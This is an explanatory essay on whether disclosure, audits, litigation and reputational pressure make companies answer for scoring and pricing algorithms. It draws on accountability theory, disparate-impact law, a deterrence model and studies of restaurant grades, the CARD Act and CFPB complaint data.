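# Whether incentives and public scrutiny can make deployed algorithms accountable to the people they affect

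## What does it mean for an algorithm to answer to the people it affects?

Companies use algorithms to set prices, score borrowers and tenants, rank job applicants, choose who sees an advertisement and answer consumers' questions. An algorithm here means any computer procedure, from a short list of fixed rules to a large trained model, that already makes or shapes decisions about people. Algorithmic accountability is the effort to make companies explain the results of their algorithms and face consequences when those results are wrong or unfair. Its central concept comes from the study of government, and many of its measurements come from American civil rights law.

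Suppose a lender scores a woman's loan application with a statistical model and refuses her. Before she can do anything about the model's role, she has to know that one was used, and a refusal letter reads much the same whether a clerk or a model made the decision. Then she has to learn that something went wrong. Her file might contain an error, such as a debt she paid off years ago. Or the model might turn down people like her too often, which is harder to discover because no single refusal shows a pattern. Inspecting the model may not help her either. The *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued by the Justice Department and other federal agencies, describes many automated systems as "black boxes" whose workings are unclear to most people and sometimes even to the developer.

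If she gets that far, she has to trace the fault to a company. The lender may have bought the model from a vendor, and the vendor may have gotten the faulty record from someone else. Someone with power over the company at fault then has to impose a consequence. The system has to change as a result, or the next applicant will face the same model. Someone also has to check again later, because companies retrain and replace their models, and a new version can bring back an old fault.

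Even if each of these six steps is likely to succeed, her complaint can still be unlikely to get through all of them. If, for illustration, each step succeeds 80% of the time once the previous one has succeeded, her complaint leads to a checked change only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

### Actor, forum and consequence

The usual definition of accountability comes from research on the European Union's institutions. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes it as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. The forum may be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a court or an audit office.

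Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens kept consequences in the definition because the possibility of a sanction, even one never imposed, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" to include informal harms such as bad publicity, as well as ombudsmen, who in many countries can obtain redress but cannot formally punish anyone. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. An audit office can expose waste and leave it to parliament to act. Much scrutiny of algorithms is divided in the same way, because a researcher who finds a fault usually has no power to fine anyone.

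Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applied the definition to AI, with bank lending among his examples. In his account, the forum requests an explanation, receives a response, debates it, reaches a judgment and imposes a sanction, and the developer then updates the system. He made the update a separate step because the purpose is to improve future conduct, and punishment is only a means to that end. He was blunter than Bovens about sanctions: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." He also observed that work on accountable AI concentrates on the request and the response and often leaves out the debate.

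The loan applicant needs steps both before and after those in Kun's sequence. A parliament that questions a minister already knows that the minister exists and what the office does, but the applicant starts without knowing that there is anything to question. Olsen's formulation, which *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes, is closer to her situation because it begins with establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility. Kun's sequence also stops at the update, while the applicant needs someone to confirm that the update worked.

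In her case the actor is the lender or its vendor. Nobody can fine or embarrass a scoring model, so an "accountable algorithm" can only mean a company that has to answer for an algorithm.

Transparency differs from accountability, although people often use the two words interchangeably. A lender could publish its model's entire source code and leave a refused applicant no better off. Bovens treated openness as a prerequisite for accountability, since it can give a forum information but does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it. Explanation is not enough either. US law requires lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons in an adverse-action notice. If an applicant has no way to dispute those reasons, and no one can penalize the lender for giving false ones, the lender has explained itself without answering to anyone. Bovens also distinguished consultation from accountability.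 A company that invites consumer groups to comment before a launch is seeking advice, whereas accountability concerns past conduct.

### The person scored and the person who pays

Customers can sometimes force a company to submit to outside checks. In Kun's example, makers of networking equipment have their products tested against common standards because nobody will buy a wireless hotspot that works with only some devices. Buyers notice the fault and choose a competitor's product.

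Tenant screening breaks that link. A landlord orders a report, a screening company's algorithm scores the applicant, and the landlord rents to someone with a better score. If the score was wrong, the applicant has lost a home, but the landlord still has a tenant and no reason to complain. The screening company may even have a reason to err on the side of refusal, because the landlord will notice a tenant who stops paying but will probably never learn that it turned away a good one. The gap is wider in advertising, where the advertiser pays the platform and a person whom the delivery algorithm passes over for an apartment or job ad doesn't know the ad existed. Loan applicants fall somewhere in between, because they are would-be customers whose business the lender has decided it doesn't want.

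People in this position need a forum that acts for them. Bovens's definition allows this because the forum need not be the party that hired the actor. Courts, for instance, judge officials they did not appoint. The Justice Department used a court in this way for tenant screening when, according to the joint statement, it told a federal court that the Fair Housing Act applies to algorithm-based screening services.

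Lawmakers, researchers and campaigners have tried four kinds of pressure in place of pressure from customers. Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to tell individuals or the public that a company uses an algorithm, how it works or what results it produces. In a third-party audit, someone other than the company that builds or uses a system assesses it, with access ranging from full to only its inputs and outputs. In litigation, injured people or a regulator ask a court to order compensation or a change. Reputational pressure arises when journalists, researchers or campaigners publish findings that a company fears will damage its reputation.

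Each pressure affects different steps in the applicant's chain. Disclosure helps mainly with the first steps, knowing and tracing. An audit can uncover a pattern, and a later audit can check a repair, but auditors often depend on others to impose a consequence. A lawsuit can impose one if the plaintiff already has enough evidence to sue. The company is then more likely to change if changing costs less than the penalty it expects.

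### Counting who gets through

The most common test for an unfair pattern is a simple calculation called the impact ratio. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favorable outcome, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
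| B | 100 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The best-known threshold for the ratio comes from hiring guidelines that four US federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). Group B's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold. The guidelines govern employment and do not bind lenders, but the ratio can measure disparities in any decision with a favorable and an unfavorable outcome.

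The 0.80 threshold is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A ratio below 0.80 may not count when the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. With 20 applicants in each group, 12 approvals against 9 also gives 0.75, but chance could easily produce a gap of three people. With 100 in each group, as in the table, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. A ratio above 0.80 can still count if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". If a lender approves 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of another, the ratio is 0.83 and passes, but with 10,000 applicants in each group the difference is 1,000 loans.

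The result also depends on whether the ratio compares approvals or refusals. If 98 of 100 applicants in one group are approved and 90 of 100 in another, the ratio of approval rates is a high 0.92, although the second group is refused five times as often. The ratio also doesn't account for applicants' incomes or debts, so a low figure shows that a gap exists but doesn't explain it.

### Disparate impact

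Under the theory of disparate impact, a rule that never mentions race or sex can still be unlawful if it burdens a protected group and the company cannot adequately justify it. In employment, the theory goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the employer, reasoning that Congress had aimed the law at consequences as well as motives.

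A disparate impact claim now has three steps. The plaintiff first has to show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that would reduce the disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. For an algorithm, this less discriminatory alternative might be another model that predicts performance equally well and rejects fewer people from the disadvantaged group.

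The theory suits algorithms because they have no motives to prove. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, made that case for résumé-screening software in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argued that the Civil Rights Act applies the same test to any screening device, whether it measures what the job requires, and that the theory is one of the few tools available until Congress writes new law.

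The federal government now takes the opposite view. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. Its main argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will start making decisions by race to even them out. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had outperformed the others. The example is fair, but it also counts against the argument, because the Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009 and so had already limited that kind of response.

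The dispute is over how much justification an employer owes. The Office of Legal Counsel reads the law as requiring only that a practice be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The Justice Department gave aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores as examples of what employers may use without fear of liability merely because groups' results differ. Almost any model trained to predict something the employer wants would meet that standard. The office would also require plaintiffs to show, from the first pleading onward, that the practice itself caused the difference in results, and later to produce specific evidence of an equally effective alternative. The company holds most of the evidence that a plaintiff who has never seen the model would need.

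The opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) pointed out. The guidelines may also be rescinded. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to do so had gone to the White House for review.

The rules have already changed for borrowers who are refused credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, decided to stop using disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The rule took effect on July 21, 2026 (*CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, from the law firm Cooley). Two civil rights and community development groups sued over it in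 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the groups.

In January, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) published a proposal on its 2013 disparate-impact rule. Rescinding the rule would leave the Fair Housing Act's protections in place but could make them harder to enforce, because interpretation would be left entirely to the courts, according to Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. Fewer federal agencies will now act on an impact ratio of 0.75, though anyone can still compute one.

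### Telling a change from an announcement

When a company comes under pressure and says it has responded, the evidence can be of four kinds, from weakest to strongest.

1. The company announces a change. The lender says that it has revised its model, and outsiders have only its word.
2. The company withdraws a product. Outsiders can confirm that the old model has gone, but its replacement may treat people no better.
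3. Someone measures a change in outputs, for example an impact ratio that rises from 0.75 to 0.90.
4. Someone measures a gain for the affected people, such as more members of group B getting loans they can repay.

Either of the last two can happen without the other. The lender in the table could bring its ratio to a perfect 1.00 by cutting group A's approvals from 60 to 45. Fifteen people would lose loans and nobody in group B would gain one. This is called leveling down, and an auditor who checked only the ratio would record it as a success.

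Even a real gain does not show which pressure produced it, or whether any did. Suppose a newspaper exposes the lender, and over the next year the lender's impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.85. Interest rates may have fallen, a different mix of people may have applied, or the lender may already have been developing a new model. Journalists also tend to pick the worst figures, and an unusually bad figure often improves by itself at the next measurement.

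A comparison group helps with most of this. If similar lenders that no newspaper wrote about went from 0.76 to 0.84 over the same year, then 0.08 of the exposed lender's 0.10 improvement would probably have happened anyway, and about 0.02 can be attributed to the exposé. This assumes that the two sets of lenders would otherwise have moved in parallel, which is more plausible if they did so in earlier years.

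The comparison can also understate the effect. Bovens noted that accountability works partly because actors adjust their conduct before any forum calls them to account. If the other lenders read the exposé and quietly repaired their own models, some of their 0.08 is also due to it. A better comparison would then be with lenders who had little reason to fear the same coverage, perhaps in another country or another line of credit. But the less they resemble the exposed lender, the harder it is to assume that the two would otherwise have moved in parallel.

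## When does it pay a company to change its algorithm?

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker published *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach*, which treated lawbreaking as a choice made under risk. In his account, people weigh what they gain from an offense against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. The same reasoning applies to a lender deciding whether to repair a scoring model that wrongly turns people away. A lender that cares only about profit will repair it if

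C < p × q × F + L

C is the cost of changing the model, including any lost profit. On the other side, p is the chance that someone detects the fault, q is the chance that a court or regulator then holds the lender responsible, and F is the penalty. L is the business the lender can expect to lose if it doesn't change the model.

Suppose the repair costs $4 million, the penalty is $20 million, and the lender expects to lose no business. The lender has a 10% chance of being caught and, if caught, a 50% chance of being held liable. The expected penalty is 0.10 × 0.50 × $20 million, or $1 million, so the lender does nothing. If researchers then start testing lenders' models and the chance of being caught rises to 60%, the expected penalty rises to $6 million and the repair becomes the cheaper option.

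In this example, the lender breaks even on changing its algorithm when the detection rate is 40%. If researchers raised the rate from 10% to 35%, the lender would face much more risk but would still not change the algorithm.

A legislature could raise the penalty instead, but with a 10% chance of detection it would have to exceed $80 million. Many penalties are far smaller. California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to report on risks and safeguards, caps penalties at $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). A single penalty of that size would not justify a $4 million repair even if detection and liability were certain. New York City's hiring-audit law caps fines at $1,500 per violation.

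The four pressures act on different terms.

| Pressure | Term it mainly raises | Other terms it can raise |
|---|---|---|
| Mandated disclosure | Detection (p) | Lost business (L), if people can leave |
| Third-party audit | Detection (p) | Liability (q), if a court accepts the findings |
| Litigation | Liability (q) and penalty (F) | Detection (p), through documents the company must hand over |
| Reputational pressure | Lost business (L) | Detection (p), as more people start looking |

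The expected penalty is p, q and F multiplied together, so it can be small even when one of them is large. If auditors raise the chance of detection (p) to 60% but a change in the law cuts the chance of liability (q) to 5%, the expected penalty is only $600,000 when F is $20 million. The federal retreat from disparate impact lowers q in this way. Lost business is a separate cost, so bad publicity can cost a company money even when no court would rule against it.

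### People who cannot leave

Whether publicity loses a company business depends on who can leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to an organization that serves them badly. They can leave (exit) or complain (voice). A customer who dislikes a price on Instacart, the grocery delivery service, can do both.

A borrower does not choose a credit bureau and cannot leave it, because lenders send it her payment records and buy its reports about her. A rental applicant is in much the same position, because the landlord picks the screening company. She could refuse to be screened, but she would lose the apartment and the company would lose one fee at most. For both businesses, L is close to zero as far as the affected people are concerned. Lenders and landlords can leave, but wrongful refusals give them little reason to.

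Someone who can't take her business elsewhere can still complain, but a screening company risks little by ignoring her. Hirschman argued that the possibility of exit gives complaints much of their force. Without it, the force has to come from something else, such as a legal right to dispute a record. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards and Benn, 2025), a study of 962 AI failures reported in the media, found that the likelihood of a response depended heavily on who built the system, who was harmed and how badly.

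### Cheaper ways out

The deterrence condition compares repairing the model with doing nothing, but a company has other choices. The figures below continue the example at 60% detection, with invented costs for three alternatives.

| Response | Cost | Detection | Liability | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | 60% | 50% | $6.0m | $6.0m |
| Repair the model | $4.0m | – | – | $0 | $4.0m |
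| Withdraw the product | $3.5m in lost profit | – | – | $0 | $3.5m |
| Improve only what auditors measure | $1.0m | 20% | 50% | $2.0m | $3.0m |
| Relabel the system out of scope | $0.5m | 60% | 10% | $1.2m | $1.7m |

Here scrutiny has made doing nothing the worst option, but repair is only the fourth cheapest of the five.

Withdrawing a service can help or hurt the people affected. After agreeing to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois privacy case, Meta switched off face recognition on Facebook in late 2021. That helped people who had never wanted Facebook to scan their faces. But if a lender stops offering small loans, the applicants its model treated unfairly lose access to those loans altogether.

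When the measure is narrow, a company can improve the measured quantity and nothing else. If auditors check only approval rates, a lender can approve more people from the disadvantaged group but charge them more, or it can close the gap by approving fewer people from the other group. A company can also relabel its system to avoid a law. If the law covers only automated decisions, the company can have an employee click "approve" on each recommendation and call the model advisory.

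Regulators can make these forms of evasion more expensive, for instance by measuring prices as well as approvals, or by defining covered systems according to their effect on decisions. Raising the penalty alone gives companies more reason to evade the rules as well as to change their algorithms.

### What share prices reveal

Share prices can be used to estimate, from outside a company, what a fault costs it. If investors expect penalties or lost customers, the price should fall when the news breaks. Researchers test this with an event study. They estimate how the company's shares usually move with the market, then subtract that expected movement from the actual one to get the abnormal return. If a share that normally tracks the market falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −2%. Adding the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return.

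The results for biased algorithms are weak. Chinchankar (2022), in the undergraduate thesis *The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence*, studied news of biased AI at ten large US technology companies and found no consistent, statistically significant reaction. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied a larger sample of 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that they lowered firm value. Accuracy failures lowered it most, followed in order by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. That order fits Hirschman's argument, since inaccurate service drives away paying customers while unfairness often affects people who aren't customers. It also fits the finding in *Corporate goodness and shareholder wealth* that investors react more strongly to news about corporate responsibility when it has more legal or economic content.

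The most dramatic figure comes from finance, where Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, reported an average abnormal loss of 21.04% after AI incidents and a loss of 0.13% across the industry over three days. But they studied only five firms. If one had lost 80%, losses of about 6% at each of the other four would have produced the same average.

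Fines seem to move share prices very little. Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023), in *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*, examined 31 fines of at least €450,000 that European regulators imposed on listed companies or their subsidiaries under the EU's data protection law between 2020 and 2022. They treated these as penalties for unethical AI, although data protection law covers much else. Share prices fell significantly over an 11-day window in only three of the 31 cases, and larger fines did not produce significantly larger falls.

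It is doubtful that the fines caused even those three losses. Google's parent company lost 8.9% around a €5 million fine and Equifax lost 10.8% around a €1 million fine, and fines that small cannot explain losses of billions. Amazon lost 13.4% around a €746 million fine that the study dates to February 2022, but it had told investors about that fine in July 2021.

In standard tests, market volatility can also look like a reaction to an incident. Large price swings are more common in volatile months, and a single market shock can hit many companies in a sample at once. Marechal, Celeny and colleagues adjusted for both problems in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* and, contrary to earlier research, found no significant market-wide effect of cyber incidents from 2012 to 2022.

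Méndez-Suárez and his co-authors concluded that the fines were not deterring companies, some of which treat a fine as a price worth paying, but their share-price evidence doesn't establish this. For a company worth $100 billion, the $20 million penalty in the worked example is 0.02% of its value, far too small to detect among daily share-price movements, yet it is five times the cost of the repair. A flat share price therefore shows that investors are unconcerned, but the manager responsible for the model may still have good reason to fix it.

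Investors may also react to risk before anything goes wrong. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied US companies outside the technology industry around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used ESG scores, which rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters, as a proxy for how well each company managed such risks. Over two weeks, the shares of low-scoring companies trailed those of high-scoring ones by about 4 percentage points. The link was stronger among companies more exposed to AI, especially for scores on privacy and data security.

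From January 2023 to December 2024, however, a portfolio that bought low-scoring, AI-exposed companies and bet against high-scoring ones returned about 55%. Ceccarelli and Wang read this as investors' reward for bearing extra risk. If so, poorly managed companies pay more to raise capital, which gives them an ongoing incentive to improve. But the returns could also be high because the feared incidents mostly did not happen.

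Company filings show which harms investors hear about. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. They covered fewer than half of discrimination and privacy incidents. Companies that had only deployed a system, such as a lender using a purchased model, had disclosed the risk beforehand in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that had only supplied one.

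Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies begin to disclose a harm in their filings once someone can make them pay for it. They observed disclosures rather than costs, so they could not rule out that companies faced some of these costs without disclosing them. Disclosing a risk also doesn't mean that a company has acted on it. According to the National Law Review, 38% of S&P 500 companies cite reputational damage as an AI risk, more than cite any other.

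### Insurers

Liability insurance can weaken or strengthen deterrence. If an insurer pays the $20 million and charges every lender the same premium, a lender has little reason to repair its model. If the insurer can identify bad models and charge more for them, a lender with a bad model pays a higher premium every year, even if no one else detects the fault.

So far insurers have mostly been deciding whether to cover AI at all. Ordinary policies long covered AI losses because nothing in them excluded such losses. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most US general liability insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. By July 31 an insurance marketplace, Trades Coverage, had counted 4,078 state-level records of insurers filing such exclusions, up from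 zero in mid-2025, and 2,369 were in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). The count doesn't show how many customers have lost coverage.

It is unclear how far these exclusions apply to algorithms that score people. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* distinguishes generative AI, which creates content, from AI that processes data and makes decisions. A credit model seems to belong to the second group. But the standard form, as Lyons described it, applies to trained models that can create "content or responses", and an insurer could argue that a score is a response. General liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so a claim by a wrongly refused tenant would more likely fall under a professional liability policy. Lucas (2026), in *Why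 your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, says AI exclusions are spreading through those policies too.

An exclusion makes the company pay for its own mistakes, which gives a large lender a stronger incentive to change its algorithm. It has less effect on a small vendor that would go bankrupt before paying $20 million, and it may leave the injured person with nobody to collect from.

Some observers expect insurers to raise standards. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* points to the 2010s, when insurers' worries about hacking helped make multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, common practice. An insurer can check whether a client uses multi-factor authentication much more easily than whether a scoring model is fair, and Lyons noted that insurers have little loss history to use in pricing AI. There is little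 public evidence yet that insurers charge less for fairer algorithms. Insurers are also concerned only with faults that lead to claims, so a wrongful refusal that nobody discovers costs them nothing either.

### Norms and employees

Becker's condition leaves out employees who want to do the right thing, and they have sometimes changed a company's decisions. In 2018, after thousands of its workers protested, Google decided not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. A year later, after employees petitioned against a member of its new outside AI ethics council, Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it. An economist could count such protests as a cost, since engineers who quit are expensive to replace. But neither protest got Google to repair an algorithm that was making decisions about consumers.

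The evidence on professional norms is mostly discouraging. Research that Chinchankar reviewed described "ethics owners", employees whose job is to put principles into practice, but left unclear how much authority they had. Managers working on AI told interviewers that ethics was not a priority. One study in the review found that AI development lacked shared professional norms and strong ways to hold practitioners accountable.

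This evidence probably understates what employees do, because when an engineer notices that a model is rejecting the wrong people and fixes it before release, there is no incident, fine or headline for researchers to count.

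## Does requiring disclosure change how algorithms treat people?

Laws that require companies to disclose information are very common. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, found several hundred such requirements in the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois. Requirements to disclose algorithms are recent, so most of the careful studies of disclosure cover older subjects, such as restaurant hygiene and credit cards.

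A disclosure law can change a company's conduct in two ways. Customers may read the information and go elsewhere, which gives the company a reason to improve. Or the company may fix problems before it publishes anything, because its managers know how the figures will look.

### What has to go right

Disclosure can influence a company through its customers, but only after many steps. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes a sequence in which a law makes a company release new information, people notice and weigh it, and some of them act differently. The company then has to notice the change in their behavior, understand the reason and respond.

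For disclosure to change people's choices, they have to care about the information, understand it, and get it when and where they are choosing. They also need an alternative. Labels on hazardous substances in workplaces had little impact, according to Fung and colleagues, partly because workers had little choice about where to work. Rental applicants likewise have little choice about which company screens them. If people do change their choices, the company still has to connect lost sales with their cause. A cereal maker may blame a competitor's advertising when its customers want less sugar.

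Even if people respond to disclosure, the policy may miss its aim. Some dieters used nutrition labels to choose foods that were low in fat but high in calories. Fung and his co-authors would say the labels affected those dieters' choices but were not effective.

Disclosure rules can also change what companies do before the public sees any figures. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures on their releases came out, and food companies introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory. Managers only had to know their own results and expect that someone important would read them. But companies can also prepare for publication by making their figures look better. Some manufacturers switched to chemicals that were not on the reporting list and may have been more toxic, while others changed how they estimated their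 releases.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think disclosure fails so regularly that lawmakers should stop relying on it. They argue that it succeeds only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it properly, and people read it, understand it and use it well, and that these conditions rarely all hold. They also argue that a disclosure law can do harm by taking the place of a stronger rule. Ben-Shahar (2014) writes in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good."

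The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replied that critics of disclosure overreach and ignore many cases in which it seems to work. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), who support disclosure, examined eighteen policies in *Full Disclosure* and called such policies "frequently ineffective or counterproductive", but they thought better design could help. The critics' argument is strongest against the claim that disclosure works through customers. If nobody reads a notice, customers cannot punish the company, but its managers may still have fixed problems beforehand in case somebody did.

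### Grades in restaurant windows

Restaurant grades were long the standard example of disclosure that worked. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a letter grade from their health inspections, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years before then without the results being posted in the window.

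In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie used inspection and sales tax records to follow 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Inspection scores rose by about 5% after letter grading began. A restaurant's revenue had not depended on its hygiene score before grading, but afterward restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California.

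The fall in hospital admissions was the most important evidence, and Jin and Leslie used it to argue that the kitchens really were cleaner. Inspection scores might have risen just because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade could drive customers away.

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reproduced the hospital result and extended the data from five years to 26. The longer series showed a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California that peaked in the mid-1990s. Cases were already falling when grading began, and they fell just as fast in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

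| Year | Los Angeles County, salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grading begins in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also ran the original analysis on the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced grades, and found an "effect" of about the same size. The outbreak came mainly from eggs, apparently from a single large ranch, and egg producers had responded with testing and vaccination.

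Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They stood by the decline relative to California as a whole but acknowledged that it was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak is a more convincing explanation. Orange County's rate fell by 41% in 1998 and Los Angeles's by only 20%, so the rule would have had to reduce the rate more in Orange County, where it did not apply, than in Los Angeles.

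Ho and his co-authors did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The revenue result still suggests that diners respond to grades. But without the hospital figures, the rise in scores could again be due to lenient inspectors. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that Fung, Graham and Weil directed, reports some evidence of growing leniency in Los Angeles and grade inflation in San Diego.

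Later work in San Francisco supports the finding that diners respond to disclosure. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with the review site Yelp in which posting hygiene scores on restaurants' pages cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. Adding a prominent alert to the pages of the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second. Diners could see this information while choosing and had plenty of other places to eat, but people scored by an algorithm often lack such timely information and alternatives.

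### A notice and a fee limit in the same law

In 2009 Congress passed the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act, which combined disclosure with direct limits on what banks could charge. It stopped banks from charging a fee for exceeding a credit limit unless the cardholder had agreed to this in advance, and it restricted other fees. It also required monthly statements to show how long the cardholder's own balance would take to pay off at the minimum payment, and the monthly payment, in dollars, that would clear it in 36 months.

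In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues studied 160 million credit card accounts at the eight largest US banks from 2008 to 2012. They compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law did not cover. Before the law, fees and balances on the two types of card had moved in parallel.

The fee limits saved cardholders an estimated $11.9 billion a year. People with credit scores below 660 saved the most, about $58 per account each year. The notice raised the share of accounts paying at the 36-month rate by only 0.4 percentage points, from a base of 5.3%. It saved at most about $57 million a year in interest, roughly 1/200 of what the fee limits saved.

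Banks had warned that they would recover lost fees by raising interest rates. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of this, although their data could not rule out that higher rates offset up to 61% of the savings. Even with that offset, the fee limits would have saved borrowers about $4.6 billion, some 80 times as much as the notice.

The fee limits and the notice addressed different problems, so comparing them is not entirely fair. Many banks also put the new figures only in the PDF statement, which customers who banked online might never open. Above all, the notice gave banks little reason to change. Every bank had to print the same kind of warning, so a cardholder could not use it to find a better bank, and banks earn more interest when customers repay slowly.

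### Complaints with the bank's name attached

Disclosure can have a larger effect when it distinguishes one company from another. In March 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a database of 81,680 complaints that named the bank in each case. More than half were about mortgages. Dou and Roh (2024), in *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, examined mortgage applications in each county from 2011 to 2015. They compared banks that had drawn many complaints in a county with those that had drawn few, accounting for changes in local demand and in each bank's overall business.

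A bank with one standard deviation more complaints in a county received 10.5% fewer mortgage applications there after the complaints were published. The drop first appeared in 2014, the year after the release. Dou and Roh found no such pattern in small-business lending, which they used as a check, so a general loss of business at disliked banks probably doesn't explain the drop.

Banks also seem to have responded. Unusually high complaint numbers tend to fall on their own, but after publication they fell faster than before, mainly at the banks with the most complaints. The loss of applications faded in the long run, perhaps because the banks had improved or because borrowers had stopped paying attention.

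The benefits were uneven. Borrowers reacted more in counties with more high school graduates and more competition among lenders. Minority applicants reacted less to complaints that suggested wrongdoing by the bank, which Dou and Roh attributed to poorer internet access. Few borrowers needed to search the database themselves, because NerdWallet, a website that compares financial products, used complaint numbers in its lender ratings.

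This is the most encouraging result for disclosure in lending, but it depended on borrowers knowing that something had gone wrong, and people often don't know when a model has scored them unfairly.

### New York's notice about personalized prices

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which the governor signed in May 2025, tries to address that ignorance. It covers what critics call surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses a person's data to set that person's price. The seller must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The notice must appear at the same time as the price and at or near it, according to *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect*, a summary by the law firm Duane Morris.

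The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment by forcing retailers to give customers a misleading message. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025, reasoning that the required sentence was factual. The law took effect on November 10, four months late, and state Attorney General Letitia James called enforcement a top priority, according to Regulatory Oversight's *New York Begins Enforcing Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act* (2025).

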